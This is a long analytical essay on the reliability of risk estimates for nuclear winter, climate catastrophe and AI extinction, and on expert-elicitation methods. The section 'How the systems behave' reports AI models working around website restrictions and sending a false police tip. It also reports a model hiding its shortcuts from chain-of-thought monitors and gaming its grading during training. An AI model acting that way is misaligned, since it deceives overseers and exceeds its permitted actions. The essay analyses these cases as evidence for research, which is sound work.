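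Where evidence exists, it mostly counts against the charge of political bias. Sagan's politics may explain why he published in *Parade*, but they can't explain why later models, which include oceans and moving air, still show severe cooling from a large amount of soot. Opponents of nuclear weapons weren't the only people who took the question seriously. In August 1983, while a draft of the paper was circulating privately, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, did an internal study of the climate after a war with more than 6,000 nuclear explosions. The charge is harder to dismiss for the amount of soot, because a few researchers supply most of the estimates and nobody can measure the true amount.

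The biologists' fear of extinction has gained little support. Even 150 million tonnes of soot is far less than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs put into the air, and that impact did not end all life. But climate models can't predict whether people would share food or fight over it, so the last step in the argument is still about as speculative as it was in 1983.

### Extreme climate change

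A year after *Democratising Risk*, Kemp faced similar criticism himself over *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The paper called it dangerous that so few scientists were studying whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or human extinction. It defined extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 and asked the UN climate panel for a special report on catastrophe. In one projection, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

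Kemp and colleagues called some of the dangers they described largely speculative. For example, some simulations suggest that a common type of low cloud could break up at carbon dioxide levels the world might approach by 2100, which would add about 8 °C of warming. They still considered large uncertainties about dangerous surprises "reasons to prioritize rather than neglect them". In 2021 Kemp had objected that the field ranked AI above better-understood dangers because nobody could yet rule out the imagined mechanisms. The two positions are compatible if climate scientists have better grounds for their worst cases, and they do have physics and the record of past mass extinctions. But this means Kemp also accepts speculation when he finds the mechanism plausible enough.

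In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that implausible catastrophes already received too much attention. Climate researchers feed scenarios, or paths of future emissions, into their models. The most extreme scenario, called RCP8.5 and later SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of all mentions of scenarios in the UN panel's recent reports on climate impacts. Kemp's projection of 2 billion people used the next scenario down, SSP3-7.0, which assumes that the world still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues thought both scenarios were implausible. They also warned that apocalyptic forecasts can do harm, citing the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which helped lead several countries to force people into sterilisation and abortion. Cremer and Kemp had given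 nearly the same warning in 2021, that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, conceded that emissions as high as those in the two scenarios looked unlikely. But they argued that the same temperatures were possible if the climate reacted more strongly than expected or if people kept emitting for longer. They also denied that counting mentions of scenarios shows how much researchers study catastrophe, and pointed to other text analyses that found too little research on high warming relative to its likelihood.

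To show how risks add up, they divided climate risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.

The 1% per layer is only an illustration, but it almost entirely determines the result. At 0.1% per layer, the total is 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but high emissions do harm only if the climate and societies also respond badly. A critic of speculation would object to the same kind of calculation about AI.

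Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that will feed into the UN panel's next assessment. They concluded that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

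| Scenario | CO₂ emitted from 2024 to 2100, in billions of tonnes | Median warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old extreme | About 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
| SSP3-7.0, behind Kemp's projection | 5,140 | 3.7 °C |
| New "high" scenario, in which countries abandon climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| New "medium" scenario, in which the policies of 2025 continue | 2,814 | 2.9 °C |

Burgess and colleagues were therefore right about both old scenarios. The highest path that the designers now consider plausible has about three-quarters of the emissions in SSP3-7.0. It reaches 3 °C in the 2080s, while Kemp's projection assumed 2.8 °C by about 2070. The cloud collapse is also now more remote because it requires so much carbon dioxide.

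But Burgess and colleagues set their own upper limit too low. Their example of a more plausible high scenario had emissions similar to those in the new "medium" scenario, which assumes that present policies continue, and well below those in the new "high" scenario. Kemp's point about temperature has also held up. In 90% of simulations of the medium scenario, warming at the end of the century is between 2.2 and 3.9 °C, so existing policies leave a substantial chance of what he calls extreme climate change. The chance of reaching 4 °C is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150.

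Hausfather attributes about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between the old extreme and the present course to progress in lowering emissions, and the rest to the old extreme never having been very likely. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster describe how President Trump treated the change as an admission that the UN's projections had been wrong. But the scenario described a worst case, so it is not a failed forecast just because the world did not follow it.

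Van Vuuren and colleagues, who retired the old scenario, write that "plausibility is a subjective judgment". They decline to give their scenarios probabilities because doing so would require judgments that many of their colleagues don't share. Still, their judgment changed as solar panels became cheaper and coal use levelled off. A debunking argument applies when someone would have believed the same thing whatever the facts, so it doesn't apply to this judgment.

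Nobody has similarly tested whether 3 or 4 °C of warming would cause societies to collapse. The new scenarios leave out the damage climate change would do to the economies producing the emissions, because other researchers calculate that damage afterwards. Kemp and colleagues wanted scientists to study how societies collapse, and the evidence on emissions neither supports nor refutes their fears of collapse.

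### What Cremer and Kemp doubted about AI

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp questioned several assumptions about AI. They doubted the high probabilities that scholars gave to artificial general intelligence arriving this century. They objected to guesses about the nature and use of an unbuilt system, and called the account of how it would kill everyone far from complete. They also rejected the idea that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Some researchers wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and Cremer and Kemp asked how those researchers could tell the two apart years ahead.

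| Assumption | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI of very high general ability is likely this century | Better supported, since AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected |
| Researchers can foresee how such a system will behave | Partly tested on today's systems, some of which work around restrictions |
| Such a system could kill or permanently disempower everyone | Untested |
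| Nobody can stop the technology | Open, since no government has tried to enforce a worldwide halt |
| Developers can make the safe technology arrive first | Open, since methods of control exist but sometimes fail |

*Democratising Risk* gives a historical example of stopping a technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against changing the weather for military purposes seems to have curtailed research. AI is more profitable than rain-making and much more widely used, so the precedent is weak evidence at best that AI could be stopped too. AI companies did not pause when the open letter of March 2023 asked them to, but that request was voluntary, so it was a poor test of whether a binding agreement could work.

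### Who underestimated AI

The best record of expectations about AI comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

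| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

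Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four results came from the same general improvement in language models, so they amount to little more than one surprise. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which overstates the evidence. AI systems have since moved from competition problems to open research questions, which makes the cautious forecasts of 2022 look worse.

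This is evidence against one form of Cremer and Kemp's suspicion. If enthusiasm for technology had inflated the experts' view of AI, their forecasts of its progress should have been too high. Enthusiasm may have affected their forecasts of climate technology, though. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected about half as much. The actual figure was 0.01 million tonnes.

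Although the experts were right about AI's progress, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions with answers. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or assuming that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the rule about trends.

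The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates of existential risk had forecast the near future about as well as those who gave low ones. One would expect worse short-term forecasts from alarmed people if their alarm came from a general weakness for dramatic stories, or from calm people if their calm came from complacency. But the test is not very sensitive. It combined questions about AI with others on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still get an average score. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

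### How the systems behave

Two company reports from October 2026 describe what developers saw when AI systems pursued long tasks in the real world, which nobody could observe when Cremer and Kemp wrote.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case, which *Fortune* also covered, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam.

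These incidents support one part of the older speculation, that a system trained to finish tasks may treat a restriction as an obstacle. They don't show that Claude had a lasting aim of its own or wanted power, since a tendency to keep going until it finished the task it was given would explain the behaviour. Carlsmith's scenario also requires systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and working around a restriction on a website is related to that but much milder.

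Google's report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, bears on the harder question of whether people would notice if something were wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. During one training run, Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

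The accident shows that training can remove the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. This matters for the disagreement over whether dangerous systems would misbehave in tests or hide, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety if training may have taught the system to leave things out. The system need not have planned to conceal anything, since the penalty alone could have produced the concealment. In a more reassuring result from the same report, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google had built to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

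### The chimpanzees

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned against reading too much into such behaviour. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach language to apes.

The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language. She greatly impressed people when she signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, apparently inventing a name for it. But she might just have been signing about the water and then the bird. In 1979 Herbert Terrace, whose work with a chimpanzee called Nim had raised hopes, studied recordings of Nim and found that he often copied signs his teachers had just made. Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned to form sentences.

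Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers made three mistakes that research on scheming could repeat: they attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They also worry that much of the scheming research comes from a close-knit group who already expect powerful AI soon and fear it, and who may therefore see what they expect to see. Cremer and Kemp made the same charge, but it is easier to act on here because critics can propose better experiments. For instance, a researcher can add a control condition to check whether a model still breaks a rule when it has nothing to gain.

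The two company reports fare differently by this standard. Anthropic's incidents are anecdotes, so they can't show how often a model respects a restriction. But they happened on real websites, which makes them harder to dismiss as products of a contrived scenario. Google's accident is closer to an experiment because it yielded rates and can be interpreted without guessing the model's goals. Neither company had an obvious interest in making its product look untrustworthy, although both may benefit from a reputation for candour.

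The comparison with apes is limited, partly because AI systems improve every year, whereas chimpanzees today are no better at signing than Washoe was. A sceptical verdict on one AI system is therefore weak evidence about its successors. Ape researchers wanted to know whether an animal understood language, so copying its teachers did not count. But an AI system that evades a shutdown has still evaded it, even if it was imitating stories about robots. The reason for the evasion matters mainly for predicting the system's behaviour, since a habit copied from stories may disappear with different training, while a stable goal might also guide the system in situations that no one has tested.

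### From misbehaviour to extinction

Carlsmith's estimate gives an idea of how much this evidence can change. Suppose that recent progress justifies raising his 65% for the arrival of highly capable AI to 95% and leaves the other steps alone. His result then rises from about 5% to

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.5%.

Even certainty that capable AI will arrive would raise the risk estimate only to 7.9%. Someone who thought capable AI had a 1% chance of arriving should change their mind much more, because progress has removed their main reason for not worrying. The skeptics who debated AI risk in 2023 already expected highly capable AI this century and still considered a catastrophe very unlikely, so that progress gives them less reason to change their minds.

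The evidence on behaviour bears on the middle of Carlsmith's chain, where he asks how hard it is to build AI that does not seek power and whether some systems will do enormous damage. The false tip to the police did negligible damage, far below his threshold of a trillion dollars. A reader might reasonably raise these probabilities a little after Anthropic's report and lower them a little after Gemini's refusal to sabotage its monitors. How much to change them depends on whether one expects the faults of present systems to grow with their abilities or expects developers to correct them, and people who have read the same reports disagree about this.

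No observation yet bears directly on whether a failure of control would become permanent and worldwide. That depends on what a far more capable system could do against people trying to stop it, and on how governments, companies and armies would respond. The societal consequences are also among the least understood parts of research on nuclear war, although physicists have improved their climate models for forty years. Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that a failure of control would become permanent and worldwide. Replacing that figure with 1% would reduce his overall estimate to about 0.13%, and no evidence gathered since 2021 shows that the lower figure is wrong.

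## What makes a subjective risk assessment more trustworthy?

Nobody can yet measure how likely a failure of control is to become permanent, so estimates such as Carlsmith's 40% have to rely on judgment. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such judgments more reliable. Some have worked well on questions about contaminated beef and coral reefs, where someone could later look up the answer. It is less clear how much they improve estimates of events that have never happened.

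### Testing the experts

Experts often misjudge how much they know. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts' judgements, which Bamber's team used for the ice sheets. The organiser mixes the questions that matter with test questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser does or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. One score measures how accurate these estimates are on the test questions. Someone whose ranges miss the true value on 7 of 10 test questions is almost certainly overconfident, since a person with accurate ranges would do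 that badly only about 9 times in a million. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because very wide ranges are seldom wrong but not useful. The organiser ignores experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off and weights the rest by the product of their two scores.

It is hard to check whether weighting experts by their scores on test questions works, because people usually consult experts about things they cannot measure. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore used only the test questions. They calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and scored the weighted panel on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panel did better than an equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and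 weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted panel did better in 42. They also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which would have made no difference if good scores were just luck. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain.

Cooke co-wrote both of these tests of his own method. Earlier checks by other researchers gave mixed results. In one, weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke answer that those checks left out one question at a time, which raises the weight of whoever answered the missing question badly and so puts weighting at a disadvantage.

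The weighted panels outperformed the equally weighted ones mainly because they gave narrower ranges, though they were slightly less statistically accurate on new questions. That tradeoff suits a regulator who needs a usable estimate of food poisoning. It is less suitable for somebody worried about extreme outcomes, who most needs to know what might lie outside the range.

Extinction also differs from any question that could be used to test experts. Beard and colleagues point out that organisers could score experts on short-term AI milestones, but that nobody knows how success at those relates to success at long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people with high and low estimates of existential risk had forecast the near future about equally well, so weighting them by that accuracy would have favoured neither group.

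Cooke and colleagues found that combining experts' whole ranges is usually more accurate than averaging their middle estimates, and this can be done without test questions. When 48 specialists estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, their middle estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. Combining their ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without weights. Over 570 questions, averaging the middle estimates typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining the ranges with equal weights. Surveys about AI could also ask for ranges when they ask about dates or quantities. This would help less with the probability of extinction, because nobody will ever learn a true value to compare with the range.

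### Structured discussion

Other methods try to improve the experts' answers before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a facilitator collects estimates, shares an anonymous summary of them and the reasons behind them, and asks for new estimates, hoping that the panel will converge. In a newer protocol, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), participants first study a question alone and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. They then see one another's figures, debate the reasons and clear up different readings of the question. Each participant gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these instead of seeking consensus.

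Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. The 14 questions concerned future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish, and monitoring programmes later supplied the answers. Averaging a group's first estimates cut the typical error score by about a quarter compared with the median individual, and the second round cut it by roughly another 15%. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not people their peers had recommended. Organisers who invite only well-known people may therefore miss some of the best judges.

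IDEA has also helped people predict which research findings will replicate, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. But in all these tests, participants could draw on records of similar cases. Discussion helps most when some people have evidence that others lack or when they have misunderstood the question. If nobody has the evidence, the group may adopt its most confident member's guess. Beard and colleagues warn that participants may adjust their answers to fit in, or split into camps and adopt more extreme views. They still recommend Delphi or IDEA for AI risk, because most existing estimates come from surveys with no discussion.

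Researchers have since applied IDEA to crimes that people commit with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks, and that this took weeks or months. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate such models properly. Validation should become easier for cybercrime, because if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses stay flat, researchers will know that something is wrong with it. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against yearly losses in this way.

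Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which a model's ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see promise in the idea but worry about circularity, since the systems estimating the danger are built in much the same way as those that might cause it. A simulated panel also repeats opinions from the model's training data, so even a large panel may add little to what people have already written.

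### Finding the assumption that matters most

Readers who cannot test an estimate can still find out what it depends on if its author publishes the inputs. They can do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs, usually one at a time, and seeing how much the estimate changes. For example, if someone estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities and gives a plausible range for each, readers can vary one probability across its range while holding the other two fixed.

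| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Final answer at low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI arrives by 2100 | 80% | 90% | 95% | 0.8% to 0.95% |
| People lose control of it, if it arrives | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.45% to 1.8% |
| The loss of control becomes permanent and worldwide, if it happens | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 0.018% to 9% |

The best guesses give

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.9%.

The third input can change the answer 500-fold, but the first hardly affects it, so better forecasts of when AI will arrive would do almost nothing to settle the question. A reader who would act on any risk above 1% mostly needs to know whether the third probability is more than about 5.6%, since 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.056 ≈ 1%.

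Sensitivity analysis doesn't make an estimate more accurate. The ranges are also personal judgments, and an overconfident author who put the third input between 4% and 6% would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered. Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 0.008% with all three inputs at their low values to 19% with all three at their high values.

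The inputs to a risk model may well be high or low together. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related in this way, and a model with ten inputs has 45, so most current models treat the inputs as independent. Models also cover only the scenarios their builders thought of, and participants in the workshop behind the paper suggested that many models give only a lower limit on the risk.

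The 22 workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models with different structures. If two models give different results, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. If the results match, researchers can be more confident in them, though less so if both models rely on the same unsupported premise. Two models may also give very different damage estimates and still identify the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing the damage, much as the teams at the ammonia plant agreed on how to rank the accidents.

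### Agreeing on the terms of a debate

People who disagree can also agree in advance on cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates, as the two camps of 2023 did. They can then write down what each side's estimate would become under each possible answer, so that neither side can easily claim afterward to have expected the result all along. Public registration of drug trials prevents a similar kind of hindsight.

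This has produced little agreement so far, since even the best cruxes of 2023 would barely have narrowed the gap. But both sides did learn from the debate where they disagreed, which they would not have learned by exchanging only percentages. Nobody yet knows whether the participants will change their estimates as they said they would, because many of the questions stay open until 2030.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

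Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the method depends on all the forecasters expecting the others to aim for accuracy, because the most accurate answer is then the natural one for them to agree on. Organisers can use the method even for questions whose answers will never be known, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

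*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters were randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcomes, or a control group. The two scored groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. This is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts doesn't have to make forecasters careless, at least when they can find useful information and expect others to look for it too.

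For extinction risk, the same scoring can reward forecasters for copying the last published median. Suppose that median was 3%, but you have studied the question and believe 0.5%. Your penalty is the square of the difference between your answer and the other group's. If you are sure the others will repeat 3%, your best answer is 3%. If you think they are equally likely to repeat 3% or reach 0.5% as you did, your best answer is 1.75%, which nobody believes. If everyone copies the same number, everyone gets a perfect score, whether that number is 3% or 30%.

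Organisers can reduce such herding by asking new questions and keeping earlier answers secret. This is hard for extinction through AI because the most famous estimates are already public. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring because ordinary tournaments provide feedback too slowly. They accept that the gains may be modest and limited to plans for the next one to five years, but think even this could save a great many lives.

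### Separating forecasts from ethics

Cremer and Kemp's first reform is meant to keep a researcher's values out of the forecast. *Democratising Risk* divides the field into four subjects: "extinction ethics" (how bad the end of humanity would be), "existential ethics" (which forms of society are better or worse), the causes and probability of global catastrophes, and the causes and probability of human extinction. The first two are mainly philosophical, but scientists can study the last two without deciding what would make the future valuable.

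Separating estimates of a catastrophe's probability from judgments about its importance would prevent some confusion. A total utilitarian and someone who cares only about people now alive could use the same estimate of the chance that everyone dies, then disagree openly about how much that outcome matters. The separation is harder for risks such as permanent tyranny, because people have to say what counts as tyranny before they can estimate its probability. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with futures that most moral theories would condemn.

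Separating ethics from forecasting would still leave much disagreement. In 2022, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely even about the risk of extinction, which requires almost no ethical judgment to define. The separation can't resolve disagreements about what AI systems will do, or stop hopes and fears from influencing a forecast without the forecaster noticing.

### Bringing in other people

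Cremer and Kemp's most ambitious proposal is to change who does the research and who judges its recommendations. *Democratising Risk* calls for researchers with more varied backgrounds and values, surveys of what people want from the future, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposed policies. Cremer and Kemp base their claim that varied groups judge more accurately on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones.

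In Hong and Page's model, each problem-solver searches for better solutions in a particular way and eventually gets stuck. A varied group does well because its members get stuck in different places, so one can carry on where another stopped. But the model assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution. People who estimate the chance of extinction have no comparable way to score their answers, so they may not notice when a newcomer has improved on them.

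Variety can also help by making people's errors less alike. Suppose that 100 equally good judges read the same books and talk to one another, so that the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5. Their average is then only as reliable as that of

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent judges. If the organiser recruits more widely and the correlation falls to 0.1, the 100 judges are worth about nine independent ones. Adding more people from the same circle would achieve almost nothing.

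After a workshop in May 2023, eighteen researchers argued in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023) that the evidence is too sparse to justify a single approach, so the field should pursue several. They want to involve neglected disciplines such as anthropology and archaeology, and more people from outside the United States and Northern Europe. They also want a wider group, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches get support. They accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

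The statement presents no evidence that a more varied field has made better estimates. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that it left unclear which approaches deserved more attention and which should stay marginal. Another suspected that "diversity" would in practice mean more left-wing environmentalists and no supporters of Donald Trump. A third warned that the most assertive unorthodox groups tend to crowd out quieter ones. Futerman replied that spreading control over support would help, though imperfectly. Anyone who wants variety in order to reduce shared errors should also look for people who find the danger implausible, including those who dislike the field's politics.

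The main objection to relying on variety is that extra judges do not supply missing evidence. Nobody in any country has seen what happens when people lose control of a machine more capable than themselves. The average of a thousand guesses from all over the world at the third probability in the table would still be a guess. Including the public may even make the estimate worse, since the public's answers can change enormously with the wording of the question. Citizens can reasonably decide which futures they want to avoid, but that doesn't qualify them to estimate how likely those futures are.

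Outsiders can still point out an assumption that everyone in a field shares. For example, Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out the gap in the cosmic-ray argument for the collider's safety.

Beard and colleagues describe another case, from an unpublished project by the risk researcher David Manheim. He asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not do the same, and had the specialists describe what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still called it impossible, and that person now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. Manheim may simply have persuaded the others, so their later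 estimates were not necessarily better. But other people can check the remaining sceptic's reason against the record of past epidemics, which they could not do with an unexplained claim that such a disease is impossible.

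## Should funding and public policy rest on such estimates?

Estimates of the risk of extinction through AI remain far apart even on careful panels, and donors and governments have to make decisions in the meantime. They might use an estimate to justify studying a danger, to rank it against other dangers, or to defend rules that cost people money or restrict their freedom. A mistaken estimate does far more harm if it leads a government to ban a useful technology or allow a deadly one than if it leads to a few unnecessary research posts. An estimate can therefore be good enough for one of these purposes and too weak for another.

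### Is the danger worth studying?

The best-known argument against studying remote possibilities comes from a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who discussed immortality, mind-reading machines and other technologies that nobody knew how to build. Their arguments start from an "if" that is easily forgotten, so that an improbable future seems to create obligations today. For example, if scientists could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a fair question about an imaginary situation, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

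The same step can go unnoticed when people extrapolate a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain implant at 2 bits a minute, and about four years later they could do so at 40. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at this rate they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that controlling a device by concentrating hard is different from transmitting thoughts, and that the trend therefore did not support the projection.

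He considered such speculation misleading, and also wasteful because ethical concern is scarce. While ethicists debated mind-reading, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on some patients' moods. He contrasted such speculation with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He didn't object to philosophers using fantastic scenarios to examine their values, as long as nobody mistook the scenarios for forecasts.

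The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they could still change course, and some of the most important ethical questions would go unasked. An outcome can be terrible enough to be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. Roache thought ethicists and scientists should direct their efforts to whatever is most valuable, whether in the present or the future.

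Nordmann and Roache can agree that attention is scarce, but they disagree about whether to allocate it by a scenario's probability alone or by its probability and stakes together. Nordmann restated his plea in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), and others still use it. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) warn that ethicists of quantum technology may repeat the mistakes of the nanotechnology debate, partly because claims of novelty attract funding. They also acknowledge the opposite danger of dismissing a new problem as an old one.

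AI is an awkward case for Nordmann's advice. One of his examples of an incredible future was human-level AI by 2050. Bostrom had argued in 2006 that ruling out such AI by then was a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that this turned a lack of certainty into a reason for concern. Bostrom's caution looks better in 2026 than Nordmann's dismissal. But Nordmann's list also included immortality and factories that assemble goods molecule by molecule. Neither has seen comparable progress, so someone who had worried about everything on the list would have wasted much of the effort.

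In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar tries to keep the useful part of such speculation. He thinks ethicists should stay within a "technological horizon", the range of futures they can understand fairly well from present AI and institutions. Within it, they should look for features of a system that make harm more likely, without predicting how everything will turn out. His example is machine-learning systems that help decide how to treat people. Researchers warned early that these systems could discriminate against minorities, and proposed ways to prevent it. The harm has so far been smaller than their work might have led people to fear, and Lazar thinks the warnings are one reason.

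Lazar's example also shows why a successful warning can look foolish afterwards. However, he leaves open the hardest case, asking whether truly transformative AI lies within his horizon. He also criticises much of the theory of existential risk for assuming that superintelligent AI would kill everyone regardless of the society around it. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* similarly defends speculative scholarship, provided scholars explain what their scenarios are useful for and avoid treating technological outcomes as inevitable.

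The strongest reason to study an uncertain danger is that the answer could change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. It is worth buying if the catastrophe is more than 1% likely. A government thinks the probability is either 0.1% or 3%, and considers the two figures equally plausible. The average is 1.55%, so without more research it should buy the safeguard, for an expected gain of

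1.55% × $1 trillion − $10 billion = $5.5 billion.

If researchers could first find out which figure was right, the government would buy the safeguard only if it was 3%. It would gain $20 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $10 billion. That is $4.5 billion more than it would gain on average without the research, so the research is worth up to that amount. If everyone had agreed on 3% from the start, the research would have been worth nothing for this decision.

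Disagreement is thus a reason for research, provided the research has some chance of settling the question. In this example, research with a one-in-ten chance of doing so would still be worth $450 million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that there is a reason for research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

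### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

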